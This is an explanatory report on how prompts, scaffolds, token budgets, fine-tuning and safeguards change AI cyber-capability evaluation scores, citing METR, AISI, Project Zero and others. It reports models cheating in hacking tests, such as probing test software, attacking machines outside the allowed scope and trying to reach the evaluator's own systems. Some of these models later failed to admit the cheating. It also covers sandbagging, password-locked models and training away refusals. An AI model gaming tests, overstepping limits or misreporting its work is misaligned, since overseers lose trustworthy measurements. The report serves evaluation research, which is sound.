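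The 7% was also a poor guide to what GPT-4 could do without a description. The original agent identified the right flaw in a third of cases but usually failed to exploit it. Fang and colleagues suspected that better planning and helper agents would improve the result. According to *xOffense* (2025), a follow-up tested teams of GPT-4 agents without descriptions on 14 real flaws, and they exploited 18% on one try and 42% within five.

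Stronger models have since gone much further. In early 2025, the best agents in *CVE-Bench* exploited up to 13% of its flaws without a description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) records that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 90% by February 2026, without descriptions or source code, on a subset of 34 of the 40 tasks. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had gained full control of the target program for 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, which uses much stricter automatic checks. Models can now do what the 2024 headline suggested, although that does not show that GPT-4 could.

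### Models that break the rules of the test

Web search was allowed in the GPT-4 study, but models also take shortcuts that testers have forbidden. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined this in tests where a model must find a hidden flag by hacking a simulated system within set limits. AISI counts any action outside those limits as cheating, without assuming that the model means to deceive. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target and probed the testing software for the flag. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

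AISI could not rely on the models to report their own cheating. They often did not acknowledge it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI used another model to search the records of each attempt for cheating, and treats the resulting counts as a lower bound because that model may miss cases. For AISI's published capability results, staff also read the records by hand, and to the best of AISI's knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. This is useful information about f, and publishing it does not help an attacker.

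CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found similar behaviour in its own tests. Some models looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online. Others crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. An automatic grader may accept this if it checks only that the server has gone down.

How evaluators score such attempts can affect the result more than anything else. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, roughly the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. If it had published only the largest, readers would have had no way to discover that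 much of the model's apparent success came from exploiting bugs in the test.

### What a report of success still owes its readers

A developer can usually keep the prompt and scaffold secret and still make a success credible. But it has to state what information the model had, including any source code, worked examples, internet access or description of the flaw, and whether the answer was public before the model's training ended. It should also describe what people contributed during the attempt, especially whether an expert suggested an approach or chose which of the model's ideas to pursue.

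The report must then explain how the testers verified the success: what the grader checked, how many attempts they made and whether anyone looked for cheating. CAISI recommends sharing records of test attempts, or at least information about the set-up and review process, so that outsiders can look for problems. Full records may be too dangerous to publish, but a summary often would not be. Fang and colleagues could have answered much of Rohlf's criticism by reporting how many of the 13 successes came after the agent had opened a page containing a working exploit.

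Independent checking matters most when the product is too dangerous to release, such as an exploit for a browser flaw that millions of people have not yet patched. Outsiders then cannot run it themselves, even if it would be easy to check, so they have to rely on someone who has. Anthropic sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June, more than a month before publishing it, and few people had a stronger reason to look for a mistake.

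## How prompts, tools and scaffolds change the result

A model can fail a test because the task is too hard for it, or because a bug in the testers' software cut off half the instructions. Both failures lower the score by the same amount. In its elicitation guidelines, METR divides failures into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs, and recommends a different way of handling each.

### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

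METR's testers improve the set-up on a development set of tasks, then take the score from a separate test set. Before looking at failures, they should give the model some basic help: training in following instructions and using tools, room to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can see, and a way to manage long tasks.

A spurious failure is one with an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include cut-off instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and a model submitting its answer unchecked when it has plenty of tokens left. Testers should correct every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final test. They can remove the fault and run the task again, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success.

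A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical idea or lose track of something it read earlier. Testers should make an honest effort to reduce such failures on the development set, but any that still occur on the test set count against the model.

In a trade-off, a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes a long task, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. Testers can correct trade-offs during the final test, as they would spurious failures, or they can work on the most important ones beforehand and count any that remain as real failures.

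"Real" is a slightly misleading name, because METR includes failures that a better scaffold would prevent if someone did the hard work of building it. METR also says it has not tested by experiment whether failures fall into these classes, and it describes its advice as informed guesswork. The classes are still useful because they support very different conclusions about the model. Suppose the model solves 40 of 100 tasks. If 50 of the 60 failures were refusals, the score is weak evidence about the limits of its ability. If all 60 were reasoning errors that remained after weeks of work on the set-up, the score is fairly good evidence of a limit. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the records of the runs, or at least a summary of why they failed, as well as the score.

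### Meta's exploitation tests

The large gain that GPT-4 Turbo made with a new scaffold, mentioned earlier, came when Google researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests in 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the tests that April to measure how well language models could exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. Software generated most of the programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. It also produced a working solution for each random program to guarantee that it was solvable.

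One set of tests involved buffer overflows, in which a program copies the user's text into a space too small for it and the excess overwrites a number stored nearby. In one example Meta published, the solution is 92 characters of filler followed by characters that the computer reads as a number between 8316 and 8337. A model scored 0.5 for changing the number at all and 1 for getting it into the right range. Another set covered more varied memory flaws, and a model had to find an input that crashed the program.

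The models did badly, with most scoring 0 on the buffer overflows and GPT-4 Turbo scoring 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues expected exploitation to improve as models got better at coding, but concluded that current models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand (2024) worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown software flaws. That June, they objected to how Meta had posed the tasks. Meta's prompt gave the model the whole program and required it to reply with a single string in a fixed format, without any reasoning. The model could not run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right.

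One of GPT-4's answers under this prompt, four Bs followed by a row of As, shows the difficulty. The program reads the first four characters as a number and the next four as the length of the text to come. Four As, read as a length, mean more than a billion characters. The whole answer had only a few dozen, so the program would have rejected it without crashing. But the program also prints each number it reads, so a model that could run it once would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

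Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, Naptime, made this possible. The model could look up parts of the source code, write Python scripts to build an exact input, and use a debugger to watch the program run. It could also reason at length, over up to 16 steps per attempt. When it reported success, separate software checked the claim.

They first repeated Meta's test with the original prompt, then ran the same tasks in Naptime. The table gives their buffer overflow scores. When a model had 20 attempts, its best one counted.

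| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

### What each change contributed

Glazunov and Brand announced an improvement of up to 20 times. That figure compares the 0.05 in Meta's paper with the 1.00 that GPT-4 Turbo reached in Naptime after ten attempts, so it combines the effects of the new set-up and of more attempts. When both set-ups had the same number of attempts, Naptime raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71 with one attempt and from 0.20 to 1.00 with 20.

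Extra attempts helped much less under Meta's prompt. They raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20, and every solution that scored earned only half marks, because the model had changed the number without getting it into the right range. Glazunov and Brand expected scores under this prompt to level off at about 0.5 no matter how many times the model tried.

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro could therefore solve all or nearly all of these tasks with suitable tools, but neither fully solved any of them in 20 attempts under Meta's prompt. Meta's version had a sensitivity close to 0 as a test of whether a model could exploit such programs with ordinary tools. By the formula given earlier, a failure on it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether the model could do so.

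For Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, the wording of the prompt mattered most. Meta's prompt never mentioned that the model had to exploit a memory flaw, and at first Naptime's prompt didn't either. Glazunov and Brand then added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, and Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Much of its earlier failure had been spurious, in METR's sense. Glazunov and Brand expected the sentence to also help GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had gained almost nothing from the tools.

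On the crash tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 both in Meta's paper and when Glazunov and Brand repeated them. They then compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it detects a memory error. GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled to 0.32, although it had the same prompt and still no tools. Presumably some of its inputs had already been causing memory errors without a visible crash.

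Twenty attempts brought this score to 0.42, and 20 attempts in Naptime brought it to 0.76. With a single attempt, however, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.36 in Naptime, barely more than the 0.32 it had scored without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime (0.26) than without it (0.28). On these tasks the tools were useful mainly to a model that could try repeatedly. (Glazunov and Brand's headline gives the improvement as 0.24 to 0.76. The 0.24 is apparently the best score of any model in Meta's paper, since GPT-4 Turbo's was 0.16.)

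The 0.76 score was too high. Some of the programs contained a check that crashed them whenever they read an unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. Glazunov and Brand removed the check and ran the tests again. With 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in Naptime and 0.32 without it. Naptime still made a large difference, but more than a quarter of the original score had depended on crashes caused by the check.

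A scaffold can also be too demanding for a weak model. To succeed in Naptime, a model has to request the right code, write valid Python, run the target and report the result, and smaller models had trouble doing all of this in one attempt. Glazunov and Brand left out Mistral's models because they could not get the scaffold to work reliably with Mistral's interface. Recording zeros for those models would have made a software problem look like a lack of ability.

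### Why outsiders could settle this dispute

Meta had released its tests and code and described how it scored the answers. Glazunov and Brand could therefore repeat the original experiment, confirm that their scores roughly matched Meta's, and then change the set-up. If Meta had published only the score of 0.05, they could have said that poor elicitation might have lowered it, but they could not have shown that it did, or by how much.

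Project Zero's rerun did not show that the models of 2024 were dangerous. Every test program contained a flaw, and the model always supplied its input on the command line. In a large real system, much of the work is finding where to look and understanding what an attacker can control. Project Zero thought that models still had to improve substantially before they would make a meaningful difference to its researchers' daily work.

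Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, cites the case as an example of a company ruling out a capability on the basis of poor tests, but agrees that the model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. Meta's general conclusion was probably correct in April 2024, although its tests gave little reason to believe it. Glazunov and Brand were more worried about later models, because a test that gave models so little chance to succeed could miss a breakthrough.

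### Different scores on RE-Bench

Outsiders have not been able to settle a similar disagreement about RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research engineering tasks, such as making code run faster. A model scores 0 for the solution it is given at the start and 1 for matching a human expert's solution. According to Stein-Perlman, METR got 0.51 from one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, while Anthropic got only 0.21 from the same model on the same part.

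Anthropic's report on the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is consistent with the lower figure. Anthropic ran modified versions of four RE-Bench tasks and got an average score of 0.2386, which it described as a very mild improvement on the earlier model, within the noise. It also warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, differences it hoped to reduce.

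If Stein-Perlman's figures are right, the difference between the two testers' scores for one model (0.30) was about ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for two successive models (about 0.03).

Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse than METR's, but allows that there may have been a good reason. Anthropic's modifications may have made the tasks harder, or METR may have allowed more time or more attempts. Harder tasks would leave nothing to fix, but if a fault in Anthropic's infrastructure was limiting the model's performance, the failures would count as spurious under METR's guidelines, and Anthropic would be expected to fix the fault and rerun the tasks.

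Anthropic described its elicitation in general terms. The model had various tools, and staff read its failures and revised the prompts to address them. They also tried self-reflection and an external memory. This is evidence of real effort, but nobody could rebuild the set-up from the description to find out what explains the missing 0.30.

Even a score of 0.51 would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet only about halfway to the expert's solution. Later models have gone much further. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which compiles METR's published run logs, lists an average of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6 on a version of the benchmark that scores each run as pass or fail.

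A change in scoring can affect a result even more than a change of tester. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a RE-Bench score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives an average of 0.73. The earlier score and the reason for the change come from Stein-Perlman's account.

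The same model can get a low or high score depending on whether the evaluation averages its runs or counts only the best one. If five runs scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.75, the average would be 0.15 and the best score 0.75. The best run is often the fairer measure when the goal is fast code, because a machine-learning engineer can time the results and keep the fastest.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, because it expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic and OpenAI later gave their models one attempt at such tasks.

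Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its critical levels for machine-learning research, the levels at which Google thinks a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. That conclusion may have been right with either score. But a reader would have thought the model was a long way from an expert's performance after seeing 0.15, and fairly close to it after seeing 0.73. The summary in Google's model card does not list the number of attempts beside the 0.73.

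### One model under several scaffolds

Naptime made a very large difference partly because Meta's set-up gave the model no tools. Comparisons between scaffolds that all let a model run commands usually find smaller effects, which can be positive or negative.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested two leading models of the time on 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The standard scaffold let the model run commands and prompted it to reflect, plan and keep a log before each one. Other versions removed everything except the commands, added web search, or added a more flexible terminal that kept its state from one command to the next. Each model had three attempts per task.

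With the flexible terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven solved tasks to eight, while GPT-4o dropped from seven to four. Web search also raised Claude's total by one task and lowered GPT-4o's by one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra tools let the models do more but were harder to use, which could outweigh the benefit.

These numbers are small, and a difference of one task could be luck. But they show the risk of choosing a scaffold on one model and then using it to test another. The two models looked equally good with the standard scaffold, while Claude looked twice as good with the flexible terminal. METR's guidelines recommend running several versions and taking the best result, or explaining why the chosen version should do best. By that rule, both models solved at least seven tasks, so GPT-4o's result of four would not have counted as its score.

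In one comparison, newer models were less sensitive to the scaffold. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that already has limited access to a computer can keep that access after the machine restarts or the owner revokes the original login. Models had three attempts at each of 203 tasks. The study compared a basic scaffold, which uses AISI's open testing software to run a plain loop of reasoning and commands, with Codex CLI and Claude Code, the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

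The cleanest comparison is for GLM-5.2, which completed 64 of the 203 tasks (31.5%) with the basic scaffold and 66 (32.5%) with Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40.4% to 43.7% with Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 42.4% to 44.8% with Codex CLI. Chen and colleagues conclude that the scaffolds gave only modest gains, of 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points.

The figures for Sol and Sonnet 5 are not fully comparable, because the coding agents' safety rules blocked every attempt at some of the tasks. Chen and colleagues left those tasks out of the coding agents' scores but kept them in the scores for the basic scaffold. Sol completed 81 of the 181 remaining tasks with Codex CLI, compared with 86 of the full 203 with the basic scaffold. If the blocked tasks counted as failures, Sol's score with Codex CLI would be 39.9%, below its 42.4% with the basic scaffold.

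If the question is what the model can do, the 22 blocked tasks shouldn't count as failures, because a safety block doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the task. Leaving them out of only one of the two scores would also be wrong. A fair comparison would use the same 181 remaining tasks for both scaffolds. Sol's score on those tasks with the basic scaffold could be anywhere from 35% to 48%, depending on how many of the 22 blocked tasks it had solved with that scaffold. Codex CLI might therefore have helped Sol considerably or slightly hindered it.

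Claude Code raised the share of tasks in which Sonnet 5 wrote valid configuration files from 62% to 79%, though again with some tasks left out. Most of that advantage had disappeared by the end of the task. The model still had to get the operating system to accept the files and make its access survive a restart, which it often failed to do. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited reasoning about how operating systems behave, which better file-handling tools cannot fix. If they are right, these were mostly real failures in METR's sense.

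This is a reasonable reading, but all three scaffolds were general-purpose. Chen and colleagues did not try one built for this kind of task, as Naptime was for memory flaws. When several scaffolds give similar scores, the failures are more likely to be real, but only if at least one scaffold supplied what the model might have been missing. Riegler and colleagues' very small model, for example, needed a handcrafted pipeline to find the planted flaws, and it could easily have found none with either of two plain scaffolds.

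## How the computing budget changes the result

A model with a good scaffold can still fail because the test stops too soon. AISI has six hacking tasks that it estimates would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). AISI keeps the cap low to compare models over the years, and it warns that the scores understate what the models can do. A reader who saw the score without the cap or the warning might have mistaken the failures for a limit of the model.

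### A score as one point on a curve

To measure the effect of the budget, testers can let every run continue up to a high token cap and record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. Suppose a model succeeds in four runs out of ten, after 1, 3, 8 and 40 million tokens. Its success rate is 10% at a budget of 2 million tokens, 20% at 5 million, 30% at 10 million and 40% at 50 million. A published score gives the success rate at only one budget.

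The curve can't fall, because a run that succeeded within 3 million tokens also succeeded within 50 million. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the same method would achieve with more tokens. That bound is probably below what the method can achieve if the curve is still rising where the testers stopped, but it may be close to the method's maximum if the curve has been flat for a long time.

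Using long runs to estimate a model's performance at small budgets can slightly understate its ability. METR (2026) points out in a July note on measures of ability that a worker plans differently for a day than for a week. Similarly, a model that knows it has only 2 million tokens might take a more direct route than one that expects 50 million.

### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

Until late 2025, larger budgets seldom changed cyber test results much, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true of the newest models. AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response.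 Both condensed the record of earlier work so that long runs would fit in the model's limited context.

The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. An AISI run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so each late success was cheap, although the total cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

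Larger token budgets also improved performance on longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. This improvement required no particular technical skill from the person running the model, only money for the tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

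In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the models' time horizons on its hacking tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough. The longest task in AISI's earlier account of this suite was 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer ones, the estimate extrapolates beyond anything the models attempted.

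The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A tester who keeps using a budget that was large enough for last year's model could therefore miss much of the improvement in its successor.

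### Why small budgets cut off the longest tasks

On AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled human would need. AISI reports that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions, with wide variation between tasks. The pattern holds even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasted tokens do not fully explain it.

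AISI currently estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to attack The Last Ones, one of its simulated company networks. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester with a cap of 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could succeed with a larger budget. This network is no longer at the limit of what models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as weakly defended compared with the harder network that both Astra models have since broken into.

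In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects the computing needed for a task well within a model's ability to grow in proportion to the task's length, as a human's wages would. Beyond some length, the model begins to struggle, and much more computing improves its performance only a little. If this is right, a failure on a 20-hour task after 2 million tokens is almost no evidence about ability, because the model never had enough tokens to do the work. A failure after the model has used many times the expected amount of computing is much better evidence that it has reached its limit.

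### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens can use them on one long attempt or on 25 attempts of 2 million each. A long attempt gives the model room to explore and correct its mistakes, but a fresh start can steer it away from a bad idea it would otherwise have pursued to the end.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks with one simple scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts it was told whether each answer it submitted was correct. It could submit repeatedly, and on most benchmarks one correct answer was enough to pass the task.

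The table gives averages across the six models. The gain is the change in percentage points from the largest budget that published tests usually allow to the largest that McFadyen and colleagues allowed. The last two columns compare success rates when the same total number of tokens goes to one run or is split across ten.

| Benchmark | Usual and largest budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | One long run | Ten short runs |
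|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

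Fresh starts helped most on the two sets of questions that need no tools. On FrontierMath, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total reached 9 or 10 million tokens, or about a million tokens per short run. Three of the newer models did slightly worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

The last column counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. This overstates how well the models do on medical questions, because a patient could not tell which answer was right. A larger budget also helps more when the model can find out which answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct, and 8.3 points when it was not.

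### Ten failures at two budgets

AISI illustrates the danger of a small budget with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose these are its chances on each independent attempt at one task, and a report lists ten failures in ten attempts.

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens each, and in 30% with 50 million. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95^10, or 60%, at the smaller budget and 0.7^10, or about 3%, at the larger one. Ten failures are therefore the most likely result at the smaller budget, even though the model could often do the task with more tokens.

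If a reader starts with a 30% belief that the model has this ability, and a model without it never succeeds, ten failures at the larger budget lower that belief to about 1%. Ten failures at the smaller budget lower it only to 20%. If the budget isn't reported, "0 of 10" is nearly uninterpretable, because a reader who thinks the two budgets equally likely would end up at 12%, which is far from the right figure for either budget.

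McFadyen and colleagues looked through 61 published sources of scores on their five benchmarks, including model reports and leaderboards, and found no token budget in 42 of them.

The example also shows why testers should publish results for each task. If each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for a single attempt that uses the same 50 million tokens. But if 5% is an average over 100 tasks, the model may solve five of them every time and the other 95 never. Restarting would not help with those 95, while a longer run might. The tasks that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens look more like this second case, and no number of short runs would have been a good substitute for long ones.

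### Where more computing adds little

Larger budgets do not help on every task. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and the remaining 10 million added almost nothing. SWE-Bench Pro scores barely moved when the budget rose from 16 to 30 million tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

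In February, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on its software tasks with 8 million tokens per task, and the success curve had not clearly levelled off. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR's curves count every unfinished run as a failure, and a model that is short of tokens may rush to submit its work. Some of the rise near a cap can come from these late submissions, so a rising curve is a good reason to try a larger budget, though it may not help.

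The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that performance plateaus past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. In AISI's multi-step attacks, however, no plateau appeared up to 100 million tokens. The results probably differ because of where the plateau begins, which varies between tasks and changes as models improve. A budget that was sufficient for medical questions or older models therefore can't be assumed to be sufficient for a new model's cyber tests.

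### What a plateau supports

A negative claim is stronger when the testers publish results showing that the score plateaus as the token budget grows. If tripling the tokens no longer produces new successes, the model probably did not fail for lack of tokens. Readers can then assume a higher test sensitivity than a single score would justify, at least for the method the testers used.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, uses a plateau in this way. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and published the curve of performance against tokens. Gains were modest beyond 5 million. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for tasks the model completes half the time. It concluded that the model and its likely successors over the next six months posed low risk from automated AI research or from copying themselves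 beyond human control. METR also tried two other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse, and OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. Readers can use the curve without seeing METR's prompts, but they have to trust OpenAI's assurance, as METR did.

McFadyen and colleagues call a model's remaining growth weak, and count it as a plateau, if its score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They calculate this rate by dividing the rise in score between half the token cap and the full cap by log10(2). On 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, with five runs each, one extra success between 25 and 50 million tokens gives a rate of 0.9 and two give 1.9, so a single success can decide whether a model counts as having plateaued. All ten models tested on these tasks were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens. That result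 doesn't distinguish a model that was improving quickly from one that had two late successes, so a model's curve and the number of runs are more informative than whether it passed the threshold.

A curve can also flatten because the runs ended early. A limit on turns or time may stop a model long before it reaches the token cap, or the model may give up. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, and few exhausted their tokens. A model with a 30-million-token cap may therefore have used far fewer tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of four coding agents, deals with early exits by resuming the same session until the agent has used about 100 million tokens. Testers who don't resume such runs can at least report how many tokens the model used.

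Even a real plateau shows the limit of only one method. On HealthBench, scores seemed to have levelled off when each model had a single long run, yet ten short runs raised the average success rate from 50% to 78%. In *AgentXploit*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved 38.4% of tasks with its usual token cap and 45.8% with four times as many tokens. With the same cap as a purpose-built scaffold, Codex solved 46.3%, while the other scaffold solved 59.3%. Someone who tested only Codex could have found a convincing plateau at about 46%, 13 points below the other scaffold's result.

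The cause of a plateau determines whether a different scaffold is likely to help. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. AISI could not tell from the curve whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Better memory and planning tools might get it past a planning problem, but they would help much less with a lack of hacking skill.

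## How fine-tuning and safeguards change the result

A larger token budget does little to raise the score of a model that refuses the task. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy beat the experts' score of about 20%.

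The score of zero alone is not evidence that gpt-oss lacked the ability, because a model that refuses every question scores zero whether or not it could answer correctly.

### Why a capable model may fail

A capable model may fail because it refuses, because nobody trained it to use the ability in the test's format, or because it underperforms on purpose.

Format problems are easier to mistake for incompetence than refusals, which are usually plain from the output. A model may understand a software flaw and still fail a hacking test because it sends badly formed commands or starts a slow command without allowing for the time limit. Wallace and colleagues saw both problems in their cybersecurity tests.

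Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose, but researchers also use the term, without implying a motive, for a model that training has made worse at a task except when some cue is present. A developer could train a model this way to mislead evaluators, or could do it by accident, by trying to erase a dangerous ability and only suppressing it.

Using a helpful-only model avoids refusals, but the model may be no better at using an unfamiliar tool. Task-specific fine-tuning means training the model on worked examples of the tested task, or rewarding it for good attempts at similar tasks. This can fix format problems and often brings out hidden abilities.

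### Scores with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, because the two measure different things. The score without safeguards estimates what someone could do with the model after getting round its refusals or stealing its weights, while the other estimates what someone could get out of the product as offered.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the difference with four models from 2024. The companies had not released versions without safeguards, so the researchers used multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost always answered, and treated the scores as a minimum for what each model knew. They then rewrote some of the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

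OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with 10 to 15% of the dangerous requests. But o1 answered 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Gemini only about 45%. Someone who saw only how the models behaved with safeguards on would have thought them about equally harmless, although o1 knew much more of the relevant chemistry.

Excluding refusals does not reliably correct a low score. Suppose a safeguarded model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets five of the other ten right. It scores 5% overall and 50% on the questions it answered. Neither figure measures its ability, because the first counts refusals as wrong answers and the second covers only ten questions, which may have been the easiest or the least dangerous.

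Knowing both whether a model has dangerous abilities and how reliably it refuses to use them also helps a developer decide how to release it. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, offering it as a monitored online service may be acceptable, but publishing its weights would not be, since other people could train the refusals away. A model without dangerous abilities may be safe to deploy even if its refusals are weak, though its developer would need to strengthen them before releasing a more capable successor.

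Only the score without safeguards can support a claim that a model lacks a capability, but there is good reason to publish the score with safeguards too. Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal rates show whether the safeguards are likely to work on later, more dangerous models. Measuring refusals is therefore useful even when a developer already has a good argument that the current model can't do harm.

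Descriptions of the tested version can be misleading about how often it refuses. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for some tests, but Bowen and colleagues could not find out how often that version still refused. Meta described some tests of its Llama models as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing. A report that relies on a helpful-only model should therefore give that model's refusal rate on the test. Publishing this rate would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

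### Models built with a hidden ability

When a real model fails, testers cannot normally find out whether their methods missed something. To study the problem, researchers build models whose hidden abilities they already know about. A password-locked model answers well if the prompt contains a certain password and badly if it doesn't. The password proves that the ability is there, so researchers can leave it out, try various elicitation methods and see which ones recover the ability. (This makes such models useful as positive controls.)

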